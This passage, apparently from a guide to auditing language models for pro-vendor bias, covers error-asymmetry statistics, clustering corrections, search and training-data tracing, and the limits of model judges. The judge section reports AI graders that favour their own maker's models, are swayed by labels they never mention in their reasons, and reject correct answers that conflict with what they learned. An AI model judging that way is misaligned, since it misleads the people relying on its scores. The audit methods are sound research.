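| One, three or nine pages with the same claim | All the other pages | A repetition effect |
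| Seller's claim shown or left out | Question and brand | The claim itself affects the answer |

A test that changes two factors at once can't separate their effects. For example, if a model prefers a manufacturer's claim that appears on nine pages to an operator's claim that appears on one, the auditor can't tell whether the source label or the repetition caused the preference.

### Scoring the direction of each error

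For each item, the auditor takes the result that most of its runs gave and marks it as correct, an error for the seller, an error against the seller, or an error that favours nobody. An answer that reports both figures and explains the difference correctly is correct. Refusals need a separate count, since a model that declines every awkward question would otherwise look unbiased. The asymmetry is then

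A = (errors for the seller − errors against the seller) / all errors

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the errors balance. Suppose a model answers 400 items and makes 100 errors, 70 for the seller and 30 against:

A = (70 − 30) / 100 = 0.40

Suppose an audit finds 100 errors, and 70 of them favour the vendor. If each error were equally likely to favour either side, the expected count would be 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. Seventy is four standard deviations above 50, and a count at least that high would occur by chance in about one in 25,000 audits.

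The auditor should report the counts along with A. Seven errors for the seller and three against also give 0.40, but if errors were equally likely to go either way, at least seven of the ten would favour the seller 17% of the time. A also doesn't reflect the size of each error. For the Seagate disk, 0.35% and 2.5% both count as one error for the seller, although the first is about a ninth of the field rate and the second is three-quarters of it.

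Even the result with 100 errors doesn't establish a bias, because the split depends on which mistakes the items allow. Suppose that in 300 of the 400 items the only plausible wrong answer is the seller's overstatement, while in the other 100 the only plausible wrong answer is too harsh on the seller. A model that gets a quarter of each group wrong makes 75 errors for the seller and 25 against, so its A is 0.50 even though it has no bias. In this set, 70 errors for the seller and 30 against would mean error rates of 23% and 30%, so the model would err against sellers at a higher rate than in their favour.

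Separate error rates for the two groups deal with this problem, but guessing can also produce errors that favour vendors. A model that knows nothing about a disk may guess a typical failure rate, which is too low for an unusually bad disk. If the auditor chose products because their ratings proved optimistic, many of them will be unusually bad.

The audit therefore needs a control set that asks the same questions with the brands removed. "How often will Seagate's ST24000NM002H fail?" becomes "How often will a 24-terabyte data-centre disk rated at 0.35% a year fail?", and the conditions and reference answer stay the same. Suppose the model now makes 62 errors that favour the seller and 38 that go against it, so A is 0.24 and most of the original lean remains without any brand in the question.

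The remaining difference needs a separate test, and comparing each item with its masked version is more precise than comparing totals. Suppose adding the brand name moved 26 items one step in the vendor's favour, for example from correct to flattering, and 10 items one step the other way. If brand names had no effect, we would expect 18 of these 36 moves to favour the vendor, with a standard deviation of 3. The observed 26 is 2.7 standard deviations above that, which is reasonable evidence that brand names affect the answers, though much weaker than the first calculation suggested.

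A model that leans towards the vendor's answer even with brand names masked is still a problem, because it may accept any rating, whoever published it. Asking the masked question again without the rating shows how much of the lean comes from the rating and how much from guessing.

### Several items about one product

These calculations assume that the errors are independent, which is unlikely if several items concern one product. A model that has absorbed one glowing datasheet may get its failure rate, noise and power use wrong in the same direction. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, the design effect, by which the variance grows:

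design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the average number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Suppose the 100 errors concern 20 products, five each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is then 3, the standard deviation rises from 5 to 8.7, and 70 is only 2.3 standard deviations above 50. If all five errors about a product always favour the same side, the audit has only 20 independent observations, 14 for the seller and six against. Chance would produce at least 14 for the seller about 6% of the time.

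Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. Repeated runs of the same item also form a group, so 400 items with ten runs each give 400 observations. The auditor should average or combine each item's runs before doing any statistical test.

Twenty products are also too few for the usual corrections, which need about 50 groups, according to *GYROval*. With fewer groups, a Bayesian model that includes them gives better intervals, according to simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). With enough products, an auditor can use a library such as *evalci* (2026), which resamples whole groups instead of single answers. Products from one company may also need to share a group, because the same marketing department wrote about all of them.

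### Whether search caused the error

Comparing answers with search on and off is the cheapest way to look for an error's cause, since it only doubles the number of calls. If the error appears only with search on, the retrieved pages are the likely cause. If it appears in both, the model may have learned it in training, but the retrieved pages may also repeat it.

*The Popular Get More Popular* shows why the second case is hard to interpret. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in about 0.9 more answers per hundred, whether web search was on or off. The matching results don't establish that memory alone was responsible, because with web search on, at least one retrieved source named the brand in over 95% of GPT-5.5's mentions. In questions about travel, 45% of the most popular brands GPT-5.5 mentioned were already in its first search query, before it had read any page, so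 memory had helped to select the sources.

The next step is to save the retrieved pages and read them. In *From Prompt to Recommendation*, Tannenbaum (2026) compared repeated runs of the same question in which the model hadn't searched for the brand by name. Answers that cited the brand's own site mentioned the brand more often, by 40 percentage points for GPT and 49 for Gemini. Tannenbaum's company sells AI-visibility services. The data are observational, so whatever led the model to the site may also have led it to mention the brand.

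An auditor can test whether a vendor's page caused an error by giving the model the saved pages twice, once with that page and once without it. If the error appears only when the page is included, the page caused it, at least in that set. This takes a few extra model calls per item and some hours of reading. It works only if the auditor can see everything the system retrieved, and many products show only the pages they cite.

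### Tracing an answer to its training text

If the error persists without search, the auditor can look for its wording in the training data, provided the developer has published that data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the open OLMo models. The tool finds passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and lists up to ten source documents for each. A sorted index lets it search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. The public version is free, but running a separate copy requires 40 terabytes of fast storage and a server with 64 virtual processors.

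A match shows that the model could have learned the phrase from that page, but Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that the page caused the output. Ten documents can't show whether a claim appears on 12 pages or 900, so the auditor should also count the matches, which the underlying search engine allows.

The method fails when a model rewords its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens after the names in copied code had changed. If a model turned "MTBF of 2.5 million hours" into "fails about once in 285 years", there would be no shared wording to match.

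Influence functions estimate how a model's error on one answer would change if a given document had been missing from training, so auditors can use them to look for causes rather than similar wording. They compare the adjustments to the weights that the document and the answer would each produce. This requires access to the weights and the training text, and a great deal of computing. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied the idea to a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion training tokens. The computing required is proportional to both numbers, and would be more than 100 times as great for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2.

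The estimates are also weak for facts. In *Under the Influence*, an evaluation of these methods, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that supported certain facts, so they knew which text mattered. At most 35% of the ten training sentences that the methods ranked highest for a fact supported it. In one analysis, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France. For the Seagate disk, an auditor might get a list of pages that mention Seagate but not failure rates. Repeating all the experiments would take about 730 hours on a graphics processor, even though the models were trained on no more than 5.6 billion tokens.

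### Retraining without the vendor's pages

The most direct test is to train two small models on the same text, except that one model's copy omits the vendor's pages, and compare their errors. The test should include a third model, trained with an equal amount of randomly chosen text removed instead, to show the effect of having less data alone.

It is hard to remove a claim from a model by deleting sentences from its training data. When Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the sentences that supported each fact, accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% in one corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% in another. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) also found that deleting the sentences that contain both halves of a fact did not fully remove it, and that a broader removal worked better. In a vendor audit, however, deleting everything about Seagate's disks would delete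 Backblaze's failure tables along with the advertisements.

A sensible compromise is to remove the vendor's own site and near-copies of its text but keep independent pages about the product. Even then, the result applies to a small model, and a single pair of training runs may differ by chance.

Retraining on different web text would also miss anything that enters in post-training. Parikh compared saved versions of three open models after each stage of training. Training on example answers hardly changed which brand a model picked from a fixed list, but direct preference optimization moved picks away from the best-known brands by 11 to 24 percentage points. Parikh's search of the 260,000 pairs of answers used in that stage for one model found the newly favoured brands in only four answers. He suspects the shift came from the models that judged which answer was better. In one case where GPT-4o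 was the judge, the trained model moved 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends.

This was a change in preference, and nobody has repeated the comparison with factual errors. An auditor could do so with little effort by testing each saved version of a model on the same items, but only a few developers release those versions.

### Judges that share the model's beliefs

With 12,000 answers to score, an auditor will probably use another model as a judge, and that model may have learned the same marketing claims. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave judges a reference answer and asked only whether another answer matched it. When they replaced the true references with false ones, GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It was rejecting answers that matched the reference because they conflicted with what it had learned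 in training. A judge that has learned the claim that good disks fail at 0.35% a year might likewise mark 3.30% wrong, even when the reference gives the correct range.

GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than 3 points on every set. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that the problem could grow with newer models, but bases this warning on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting text in another task. Lee and colleagues measured the problem directly, so their result is the better evidence, and it supports using a strong judge.

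Judges also wrongly reject answers more often than they wrongly accept them. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that had only reference answers wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers and wrongly accepted five, mostly because the references were incomplete. Operators' accounts vary more than sellers' figures, so false rejections may be more common among answers that draw on practitioners. A person should recheck the answers marked wrong and a sample of those marked right.

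Labels can sway a judge too. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those from an unknown source, but almost never mentioned the label in their written reasons. Giving the judge tools to check the facts doesn't always help. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that a database transfer had moved all 200 rows, but still marked it as failed because a false note from an "expert" said it had gone wrong.

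Some models favour their own maker when they grade answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but carried different labels. Anthropic's agent gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets. Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

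The safest course is to give the judge less to decide. For numerical items, the judge can extract the figure, and a simple program can compare it with the range. For other items, the auditor can replace company names with letters and use judges from different developers. Jack and colleagues counted a brand as recommended only if two judges agreed. The judges' lists overlapped by about two-thirds, so this rule misses some real recommendations.

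### Experts, leaks and changing models

The people who write the reference answers may have commercial ties. The auditor can ask them to disclose these ties and have two experts with different employers answer each item separately, without seeing the vendor's answer. If the experts disagree, they should settle the answer or drop the item before the auditor tests any model. The auditor can also include a few items whose answers he or she already knows, to check whether an expert's mistakes favour one company.

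Published test items can end up in training data, and a model that has memorised them will look less biased than it is. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a testing programme from July 2026 that keeps its data hidden from developers for this reason. A small auditor can't fully hide its questions from the developer of a commercial model, because they pass through the developer's servers, but it can keep the reference answers private. Writing new items of the same kind for each audit also helps. If the model does much better on the old items, they have probably leaked.

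A model can change during an audit, and providers sometimes change how they run a model without renaming it. The auditor should log the version, date and settings of every call, and compare the first half of the answers with the second to check for changes. Without a log, the settings may be impossible to confirm later. For one of Żatuchin's data sets, one document gives the temperature as 0.3, another gives it as 0.7, and nothing in the files shows which is right.

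Żatuchin also had to withdraw results from his study because they came from computer-generated test data, which a later step in the analysis had put in place of the real answers. Another error was counting the accounting firm EY wherever those two letters occurred inside a word, which made the firm seem to appear in 2,912 of 3,750 answers. The corrected count was 437. Żatuchin's company sells a product based on the method, but he published the corrections in detail. Readers of any audit should be able to check its data in the same way.

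An auditor can get some protection against unnoticed changes by alternating between the named and masked versions of each item. A change halfway through then affects both versions, so the comparison remains fair.
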